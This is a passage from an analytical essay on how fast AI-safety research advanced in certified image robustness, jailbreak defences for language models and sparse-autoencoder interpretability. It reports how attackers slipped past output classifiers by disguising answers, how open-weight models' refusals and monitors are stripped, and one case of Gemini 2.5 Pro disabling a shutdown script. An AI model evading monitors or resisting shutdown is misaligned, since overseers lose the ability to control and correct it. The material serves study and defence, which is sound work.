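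With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a sample of 500 ImageNet images at a distance of 0.5. The best earlier figure at that distance was 16%.

### How sudden was it?

The 16% figure is for PixelDP, the first certified defence to work on ImageNet, which Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy adds randomness to database queries so that changing one record barely affects the probability of any answer. Lecuyer's team treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. With enough noise, a small change to the pixels can alter the average score of any label by at most a factor e^ε plus a small amount δ, where ε and δ depend on the noise. If the leading label is far enough ahead, it must stay ahead. They put the noise into a small network in front of an existing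 ImageNet classifier, and certified 59% of images at a distance of 0.09 and 40% at 0.2.

At least two other groups had already proposed similar noise-based voting schemes in 2017 and 2018, without proving anything about them. Attackers had also broken some defences that used too little noise. Later in 2018, Li and colleagues derived a stronger guarantee from the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

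Cohen and colleagues set out all three formulas side by side, so they can be compared on the same vote. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, the differential-privacy formula gives a radius of about 0.14, the Rényi formula 0.40 and the 2019 formula 0.50. In this example, most of the improvement in the proof came from the little-remembered Rényi formula.

A loose proof also does harm indirectly, by requiring more noise. To certify a distance of 0.5 from the same 84% vote, the original formula needs about three and a half times as much noise as the 2019 one, and a network's vote rarely reaches 84% under that much noise. This is probably one reason PixelDP labelled only 33% of ordinary images correctly at the setting that certified 16%.

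Between February 2018 and February 2019, the odds of a certified correct answer at 0.5 rose about fivefold. AI Impacts' method can't be used to measure this jump in years, because PixelDP is the only earlier data point. The jump still counts as a breakthrough as defined earlier. Researchers stopped trying to bound a large network's internal computations and began counting votes among its outputs, and ImageNet, previously out of reach, became a standard test. But a weak first version of the idea already existed in 2018, and the paper that usually gets the credit perfected it. Korzekwa found the same pattern in much older inventions.

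### Gains from other people's models

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet for smoothing methods. The last column gives each method's accuracy on ordinary images at the setting used for a distance of 0.5.

| Year | Main change | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 3.0 | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Differential-privacy proof | 16% | – | – | 33% |
| 2019 | Tight proof | 49% | 37% | 12% | 67% |
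| 2020 | Training aimed at a larger radius | 57% | 43% | 14% | 68% |
| 2022 | Off-the-shelf diffusion denoiser | 71.1% | 54.3% | 13.1% | 82.8% |
| 2022 | Repeated denoising with extra votes | 77.8% | 67.0% | 25.8% | 84.0% |
| 2025 | Classifier tuned on badly denoised images | 74% | 64% | 29% | 79% |

In 2019, a version of adversarial training that attacks the smoothed classifier during training had already raised the score to 56%. Progress at this distance then stalled at 57%.

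Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues restarted progress in 2022 with *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, using what they described as "no new technical ideas". Salman and colleagues had proposed in 2020 that a second network remove the noise from each copy before it went to an ordinary classifier, but their purpose-built denoiser reached only 33%. Diffusion models, which generate pictures, are already trained to remove Gaussian noise from images. Carlini's team took a public diffusion model, found the point in its noise schedule that matched σ, denoised each copy in a single step and passed it to a public classifier. The method takes under 15 lines of code and needs no training.

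Lee had already used a diffusion model as the denoiser in 2021 and got 41%. Carlini and colleagues think the diffusion models of the time were probably not good enough. If so, a large part of the rise to 71.1% came from work on image quality, not robustness. Some of it also came from extra data, because the public classifier had trained on a much larger image collection than its rivals. On CIFAR-10, where an older smoothing method had also used extra data, the untuned diffusion method scored 63.0% at a distance of 0.5 and the older method scored 63.4%.

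Whether the 71.1% result counts as a jump under AI Impacts' formula depends on which earlier trend it is compared with. It came more than a year late against the whole trend from 2018 to 2020, because that trend includes the leap to 49%. If the trend is limited to the slow rise from 56% in 2019 to 57% in 2020, the result came twelve years early. Either way, a stalled score rose by 14 points when better general-purpose models became available.

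### The best results of 2025 and 2026

The highest certified accuracy at a distance of 0.5 has not clearly risen since 2022. *DensePure* (2022) raised it to 77.8% by denoising each noisy copy in several steps, repeating this 40 times and taking a vote. In the same paper, a rerun of the Carlini team's method scored 74.0%, so the like-for-like improvement was 3.8 points.

To address the errors that denoising leaves behind, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise that would make the denoised image as misleading as possible, then trained the classifier on the results. Their 74% is 6 points above the best diffusion baseline they list, but it was measured on 100 images, so the margin of error is about nine points either way. The gains at larger distances look more promising, with 29% at a distance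 of 3.0, though the same caution applies.

The computation required has fallen more clearly. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for all 50,000 validation images at over 1,500 GPU hours. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports that *DensePure* needs up to 52 minutes for a single image. Lei, Berner and colleagues trained one network to both denoise and classify, by teaching it to represent an image the same way at neighbouring noise levels. Their method beats the 2022 diffusion method by 5.3% on average across distances, takes about 85 times less computation to run, and was still improving at the largest size they tried.

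Recent work has also returned to layer bounds. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built a network entirely from operations that never increase the difference between two inputs, such as rotations. Every layer then has a limit of 1, so the product of the limits is also 1 at any depth. Keeping the weights in this form during training used to be slow, and most earlier systems had at most 32 million weights. A faster update rule let the team train a network with 2 billion. It certifies 41.2% of ImageNet images at a distance of 0.14 and 22.4% at 1.0, compared with 14.2% at 1.0 for the earlier network they tested it against.

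Smoothing had already reached 37% certified accuracy at a distance of 1.0 in 2019, so layer bounds remain well behind on accuracy. But they need only one run of the network, and their certificates don't have smoothing's one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. Layer bounds, which smoothing had displaced, now benefit from scale too, which suggests that a method's early failure to scale may not be permanent.

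### Changes the proof does not cover

The guarantee holds for the kind of change that the noise matches, and each extension to another kind needs its own bound. Gaussian noise suits straight-line distance. Uniform noise does better for the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports 69.8% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 distance of 0.5, against 55.7% for the differential-privacy method. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extended the idea to attackers who tamper with training labels.

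The CIFAR-10 leaderboard limits the change to each separate colour value, and robustness under that limit is much harder to certify. Moving every value in an ImageNet picture by 8 steps covers a straight-line distance of about 12, four times the largest distance in the table. *Position* (2025) argues that certification does not yet amount to security, and points out that these guarantees cover only changes that an attacker adds to the pixel values. An attacker who can't change the answer may still be able to make the classifier abstain.

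Language models raise a more basic problem. A prompt is a string of separate symbols, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for them. SmoothLLM, the first method to offer a certificate against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusal to help with harmful requests), changes random characters instead. It makes N altered copies of a prompt and goes with the majority of the responses. If each copy has a probability α of defusing the attack, the defence holds with probability

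Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out. Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Ten copies with α = 0.8 give 99.4%.

The weak point is α, which SmoothLLM calculates by assuming that an attack always fails once k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this on two families of attack and found that success fades gradually as more characters change, so the assumption rarely holds. The paper assumes instead that the attack then fails with probability at least 1 − ε, and uses results from known attacks to set the values. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general, including those for models that outsiders can only query. But a certificate that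 depends on how known attacks behave loses the main advantage of the image version, which also holds against unknown attacks.

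## Defences against jailbreaks of language models

Certificates for language models still depend on assumptions about how attacks behave, so the companies that sell the models learn how strong their defences are largely by inviting people to break them. Many jailbreaks work on only one question and are of little use to an attacker. A universal jailbreak is a reusable strategy that gets detailed answers to most or all of the forbidden questions in an area, such as chemical weapons.

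Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious harm takes many steps. In its system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report published with the model), OpenAI reasons that a cyberattack needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker has to find a new jailbreak for each exchange, the effort required rises rapidly and the results get worse.

### What robustness means for text

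Image benchmarks limit how far an attacker may change each colour value, and the classifier either labels the picture correctly or fails. Text has no comparable limit. An attacker can write almost anything, in any language and over many messages, and the prompt need not resemble the original request. This leaves the set S of permitted changes in Mądry and colleagues' formula undefined, so there is no agreed worst case to train against or measure.

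It is also harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded, because an answer can break the rules and still be useless. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 very hard science questions, on which it normally scored 74.2%. Its score dropped to 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. Testers therefore have to judge how much dangerous detail an answer contains, and they usually use another language model to do this, which also makes mistakes.

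Publications use different thresholds for calling a jailbreak "universal". In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the attack must draw a detailed answer to every question on a list of eight or ten. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The same attack could therefore count as universal under only one of these definitions.

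A model that refuses everything can't be jailbroken, so a figure for jailbreak resistance means little without the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's defence puts classifiers around the language model and trains them as follows:

1. People write a constitution, a list of rules that describes which kinds of content to allow and which to block. Recipes for mustard are fine, for example, and recipes for mustard gas are not.
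2. Claude uses the constitution to generate a large number of artificial prompts and answers of every kind on the list.
3. The developers vary this material by translating it and rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. One classifier learns from the results to flag harmful prompts, and another learns to flag harmful answers. Both also train on a fixed set of harmless questions, so that they block fewer of them by mistake.

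If someone finds a new kind of attack, the developers can amend the constitution, generate fresh examples and retrain.

Most parts of the method already existed. Anthropic had already used a constitution in a similar process, called Constitutional AI, to train Claude. The new step was to apply that process to a filter, which let developers produce training data for attacks and topics where real examples are scarce.

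The published results cover two systems, the first of which was a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more red-teaming it, which means attacking it with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

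An updated version fixed most of this. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of users' requests than the unguarded model, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it needed 23.7% more computation. Anthropic tested this version on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one. The classifiers therefore multiplied the odds of stopping an attack by about 130. This is a huge improvement, but it was measured on a fixed set of attacks, and the image defences that failed had often done well on such sets too.

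A public demonstration in February 2025 provided the missing test. The guarded model held for five days. By the end of the seventh, after about 3,700 hours of combined effort, four of the 339 participants had got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. The conditions favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader gave them instant feedback and Anthropic deliberately left the system unpatched. Still, testers had found no universal jailbreak of the prototype in a similar number of hours, so the failure to find one in 3,000 hours is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds.

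### Where the fortyfold saving came from

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a successor that needs much less compute. They built it in stages and had people attack the system at each stage. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
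|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers had learned to exploit the separation between the two original classifiers. Some disguised the answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had no access to the question. The exchange classifier evaluates the question and answer together. It needed no new training, because the existing input classifier worked when given the whole exchange, but it took 50% more compute to run.

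The cascade screens all traffic with a small classifier and sends only the suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the total, to a larger one. In the final system, a linear probe does the screening. It takes a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already computed, so it adds almost no compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. To decide on those exchanges, the system combines the scores of the probe and the larger classifier, which tend to make different mistakes.

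The advertised fortyfold reduction in compute compares the last system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold, which is still large. The fortyfold figure comes from three reductions that multiply together. A newer base model and better engineering cut the large classifier's compute to about a third, screening with a small classifier reduced compute by a further factor of about 1.8, and the probe reduced it by a factor of 8.

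The biggest of these factors came from linear probes, which researchers had described in 2016. OpenAI was already running a two-tier monitor, and another group had published a similar combination of probes and cascades in 2025. The team's additions were mostly to the probe's training. It averaged the score over 16 consecutive word fragments, so that one odd reading couldn't trigger a block, and focused the training on the moments when the probe was most confident of harm. Both changes mattered in its tests. This looks like rapid accumulation, with one large step among several modest ones.

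Cunningham and colleagues compare their new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38%. But their rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the fall must have a cause other than the new design, perhaps where they set the threshold for blocking.

The gain in robustness is plausible but uncertain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. However, at the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced only three or four serious jailbreaks, and chance alone would give one or none more than a tenth of the time. The bounty programme also wasn't the hardest test available. Nobody in it found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage cascade, but outside experts did, with a lot of work and automated tools.

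### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known independent measurement is how long experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, take to find a universal jailbreak. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two unnamed models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts took ten minutes to break the first model and more than seven hours to break the second. The attacks worked on 98% and 89% of requests respectively. By then, the Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

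Nobody can convert the fortyfold rise in half a year, from ten minutes to seven hours, into years of progress, because there is only one earlier measurement, though a rise that fast looks like a breakthrough. The two times also cover different work. The ten minutes was how long an expert needed to find and apply an attack that was already public, while the seven hours included inventing a new one. A company might therefore raise the time from minutes to hours only by blocking the public attacks.

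The Institute's other comparisons suggest that the rise mainly reflects how much companies chose to spend on defences. On one model, experts needed about five hours to break the defences against biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. This thirtyfold difference is nearly as large as the rise between two models, and it exists because some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, cover only certain topics. For the same kind of request, one company's recent model took 30 minutes to break and another's took five hours. Models whose weights anyone can download took about 20 minutes, since an attacker can easily remove their trained refusals and switch off any monitor.

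More capable models were only slightly harder to break in a public competition in which people attacked models from six companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), whose team does the Institute's testing, plots each model's resistance against its score on GPQA, a science benchmark, and finds a slight upward trend. Capability measured this way accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies recalls that people once expected smarter models to understand what an attacker was doing and decline to help.

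This is good evidence that capability isn't the main driver, but it may still contribute. GPQA is a crude measure, as Davies admits, and comparing companies with very different safety budgets could hide a stronger link within each one. General progress also helps in ways the chart can't show. Claude generated the training data for Anthropic's classifiers, and those built by Cunningham and colleagues needed less compute partly because they were based on newer models. Image defences similarly benefited from better image generators. The guarded model's capability can also help the attacker, because it may be able to interpret a language or encoding that a weaker monitor can't, as the AI Security Institute points out.

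Effort is therefore the better explanation of the two, but it has to go into something useful, since researchers also worked hard on image defences that failed. Part of the difference seems to be that companies now aim for less. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch the traffic, ban accounts and patch a jailbreak after someone reports it, so it can gain a lot by making attacks slow and conspicuous, even if they remain possible. This change in approach is probably closer to a breakthrough than any single classifier is.

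### The record in 2026

The Institute's published results for 2026 show no second large improvement. In April, OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.5 system card that the Institute had found a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the Institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

OpenAI prepared much more heavily for GPT-5.6, which followed in July, using over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found initially got through the safeguards on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on none after further work. The Institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it knew about, and the Institute expected to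 find more like them.

These times aren't directly comparable with the seven hours of 2025. They are for cyberattacks, while the 2025 time was for biology, where fewer requests have innocent uses. For GPT-5.6, the testers could also read the monitor's reasoning and see immediately which messages it flagged, which no real attacker could do. Davies says that every advance by defenders has led the team to build more sophisticated attacks, so both sides may have improved even though the time has stayed at six or seven hours.

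FAR.AI's leaderboard measures something more repeatable, the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with one automated toolkit that recombines known techniques. In July 2026 the estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found nothing that worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak would cost more than $14,000. Sol is the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, which the Institute's experts repeatedly jailbroke. Both results can be true, and a buyer who saw only one would badly misjudge the model.

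The hundredfold spread on the leaderboard strongly supports the view that differences in protection come from effort. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with a known defence, and other companies already use those defences. Closing the gap between the worst-protected models and the best therefore requires no new idea, though making the best ones withstand experts might require one.

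A September 2026 result hints at progress within the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the new model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about a sevenfold rise in the odds of refusal. OpenAI credits new training techniques but doesn't describe them, so outsiders can't tell whether they are a new method or a more thorough use of an old one. A refusal rate on the company's own tests also doesn't show how many hours an expert would need to jailbreak the model.

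## Interpretability by sparse features

The linear probe in Anthropic's jailbreak defence detects harmful content, a concept its developers chose in advance. Other researchers have tried to identify all the concepts a network uses and work out how it computes with them. Progress on this has been harder to judge than progress on robustness, because there is no agreed score for how well people understand a network.

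### From circuits to superposition

Networks compute with units called neurons, each of which contributes one number to an activation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* (2020) argues that a network's basic units are features, directions in the space of possible activations that each correspond to something a person can understand. The weights between features form circuits, which are small pieces of algorithm, such as one that detects a car from its wheels and windows. Olah and colleagues also suspected that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

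Some of their best evidence came from curve detectors, neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. When the team slowly rotated an image, one neuron's response faded as the response of the neuron for the next angle rose. The team then worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, and built replacement detectors by setting every weight by hand. The replacements behaved much like the originals. This is strong evidence that the team understood the detectors, though they are only a small part of one network.

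Many other neurons had no single meaning. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them mixes 25 possible relationships. Olah's team suspected that networks fit in more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, and called this superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

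In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that superposition happens, at least in very small networks. They gave a network five features to store in an activation of two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, with some interference between them.

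Three features are enough to show how this works. The network can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Storing the features means multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. Reading one back means multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, adding the two products, and replacing a negative sum with zero.

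| Features active at strength 1 | Stored activation | Raw readings | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With superposition, a single active feature is recovered perfectly, two are recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 0.03% of inputs. Storing two features perfectly and dropping the third would cause an error on 1% of inputs, so superposition is much better. If each feature is active half the time, two or more are active together on half of all inputs, and superposition loses its advantage.

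Studying the two numbers separately would be confusing, because the first depends on all three features and the second on two of them. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so they can fit a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles and barely interfere with each other.

### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers who want to undo superposition don't know the directions in advance, and the directions alone wouldn't be enough to determine each feature's strength. In the example, the activation (1, 0) could come from the first feature at strength 1 with the others off, or from strengths of 2, 1 and 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel. The first explanation is more plausible if features are usually off.

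A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to find such explanations. Its encoder computes a strength fᵢ for each feature in a large dictionary, replacing negative values with zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength, then adds these together with a constant to produce x̂, a reconstruction of the activation x. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs to minimise the average of

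‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all the active features. In the example, both explanations reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the first has a total strength of 1 and the second a total of 4, so the first has the lower penalty. Each strength is multiplied by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

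The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of active features. For one feature with a true strength of 1 and a direction of length 1, the formula becomes (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the estimated strength is 0.9. Later designs reduce this shrinkage. More seriously, neither term measures whether a person can understand the features, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledged.

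### What the dictionaries contained

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tested the method at Anthropic on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, and looked most closely at the one with 4,096. One of the team scored 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which, for how interpretable they were at each level of activity. The median score was 12 for features, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, which meant that the scorer couldn't guess at a meaning.

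One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the word fragments on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Turning the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and no single neuron served the same function. When the team repeated the method on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, most features that responded to more than one word fragment made no sense. This suggests that the method detected something the model had learned, not just patterns in the text.

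In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) independently reached similar conclusions, using models with 70 million and 410 million weights. They had GPT-4 describe each feature and then measured how well the description predicted the feature's activity on other text, where 1 is a perfect score. Sparse features scored far higher than neurons in the early layers, but the advantage almost disappeared by the last layer. Absolute scores were modest, with the first five features in one dictionary scoring 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

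Eight months after the one-layer study, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model whose size the company has not disclosed. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each word fragment, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

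Some of these features were surprisingly abstract. One responded to coding mistakes in several programming languages but not to spelling mistakes in English. Forcing it on made the model report an error in correct code. Forcing a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum made the model identify itself as the bridge. Claude 3 Opus could explain and predict 100 random features significantly better than 100 random neurons.

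The dictionaries were also very incomplete. About 65% of the features in the largest one never became active in a sample of 10 million word fragments, which left roughly 12 million working features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. The team estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features before it had one for a concept that appears once in a billion word fragments. Finding every feature with current methods would take more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet.

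### An old method at the right moment

The mathematics behind the 2023 papers was decades old. In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field rebuilt natural images from a few elements at a time, a method called sparse coding, to explain why neurons in the visual system respond as they do. In their model, the neurons were the elements used to explain the images. The 2023 papers instead used the method to explain the activity of neurons. By 2011 researchers were training sparse autoencoders on images, according to *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025).

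Several groups had also found sparse structure in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, one of them with a sparse autoencoder. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer language model, but used too few features to undo superposition. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey and colleagues with being the first to focus on sparse autoencoders, in an interim report that preceded both 2023 papers.

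The reason for using dictionary learning had changed. Superposition explained why neurons had several meanings and predicted that a dictionary should contain more features than there are neurons. Researchers could also use much more data, which made the features clearer, and use language models to label thousands of them.

Anthropic's team had first tried to train networks without superposition, and learned why that doesn't work. Suppose a network has one on-off neuron and must predict which of four equally likely words comes next, each signalled by its own feature. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, even when only one neuron is active at a time. Because this approach failed, the team turned to analysing networks after training.

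On this evidence, the new idea was the theory of superposition, and in 2023 researchers applied an old method to it with enough data. The 2023 work still counts as a breakthrough as defined earlier, because it changed the way much of the field worked. The 2024 result came mostly from scale. The largest dictionary had about 8,000 times as many features as the one Bricken's team studied most closely, but the training objective was essentially the same. Neither advance can be measured in years of progress, because there was no earlier trend to compare it with.

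### Tests against simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It first tried to make dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately at a given level of sparsity, and the scores improved. But a perfect score was unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for a dictionary to be useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's work, Nanda admits learning little in the first half of that year.

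The team learned more once it tested sparse autoencoders on tasks that simpler methods could also attempt. A probe built from a few understandable features mostly handled unfamiliar data no better than an ordinary probe. The team had expected it to do better because it would rely on the concept itself and not on coincidences in the training examples. Results were also poor on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. One study found that sparse features made better detectors of personal information, except on English text, where they did worse. Sparse features also did not beat simple steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the activations, at making a model stop recognizing that it was being tested.

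These results partly conflict with Anthropic's. Templeton and colleagues built ordinary probes from the same few examples they used to find a feature, but couldn't interpret the probes and usually couldn't steer the model with them. They warned that this might hold only when examples are very scarce. A probe trained on good labelled examples can learn exactly the concept its designer wants, whereas a dictionary may lack that concept or split it among several features. One feature for San Francisco in Anthropic's smallest dictionary became eleven narrower ones in the largest, so a probe that used only a few of those would miss many mentions of the city.

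Sparse autoencoders did much better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. They revealed that models internally represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Using a related method, researchers found signs that a model plans ahead. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to find it, and sparse autoencoders helped. DeepMind's team considers this good evidence but notes that the investigators could access training data containing some obviously suspicious documents, so some successful approaches amounted to a sophisticated text search.

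The advantage makes sense because a probe can find only what someone thought to label. Bricken's team found three sparse features for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. One responded to base64 that decodes into readable text, a distinction the researchers hadn't thought to look for.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and tries the simplest methods first, whether or not they involve a model's internals.

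Part of the reason was that complete understanding still seemed far away. The team thinks that networks contain some clear structure that explains the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. Researchers had made progress in understanding the clear structure but very little in understanding the messy rules. Newer models had also begun to show worrying behaviour that people could study directly, so there was less need to develop general tools in the hope that they would be useful later.

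One investigation shows how much simple methods can achieve without examining a model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

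The team's main lesson was to measure progress with proxy tasks, which have objective results and stand in for larger research goals that can't yet be tested. The team considers a proxy good if success on it would make researchers believe they were closer to the larger goal. Finding a goal that someone has hidden in a model, for example, is a reasonable proxy for finding one that arose by accident. Lower reconstruction error isn't a good proxy, because a dictionary can rebuild activations more accurately without helping anyone discover or change anything.

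Reconstruction scores could be correct and still mislead because they measured the wrong thing, unlike the inflated scores in adversarial robustness, which stronger attacks could correct. The team recognises that proxy tasks can also fail. For example, a lie detector that learned to catch only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark but miss a careful liar. The team also accepts that its approach, which includes reviewing exploratory work after about two weeks, may miss some rare, large discoveries, which critics consider too great a loss.

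### Tracing circuits through features

The best argument for continuing the ambitious programme is that researchers have returned to studying circuits with better components to work with. A sparse autoencoder lists the features active at one point in a network but doesn't show how they produce an answer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) described a way to trace the connections between features. A transcoder imitates one of the network's layers, using a sparse set of features to turn the layer's input into its output. Researchers can then calculate how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in a later one.

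Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed this into circuit tracing in 2025. Their cross-layer transcoders let a feature that reads from one layer contribute to several later layers, which helps when a network spreads a feature's work across them. To trace how a model responds to a prompt:

1. Run the prompt and record which transcoder features are active.
2. Fix the model's attention, which controls how it moves information between words, at the values it had on that prompt. With the other nonlinear steps also fixed, the effects of features simply add up.
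3. Calculate each connection as a × w, where a is the strength of the earlier feature and w is the weight of its path to the later one. For example, a feature at strength 2 with a weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the later feature's input.
4. Remove the minor features and connections. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the answer and the connections that account for 95%.
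5. Group the remaining features by meaning and check the explanation by changing them.

The result is an attribution graph, a map of how the features contributed to the model's answer to one prompt. It applies only to that prompt, and because the method holds attention fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model moved information where it did. The graph also describes a transcoder's imitation of the network, which may differ from the original.

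Circuit tracing has nevertheless produced testable claims. Hanna and Ameisen used it to study whether language models plan rhymes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that they counted a model as planning only if its features predicted the rhyming word before the model wrote it and affected which word it wrote. DeepMind's team includes the discovery of planning among the field's successes and recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has the transcoders. This supports the ambitious programme, since a team that wanted only quick results probably wouldn't have built the transcoders.

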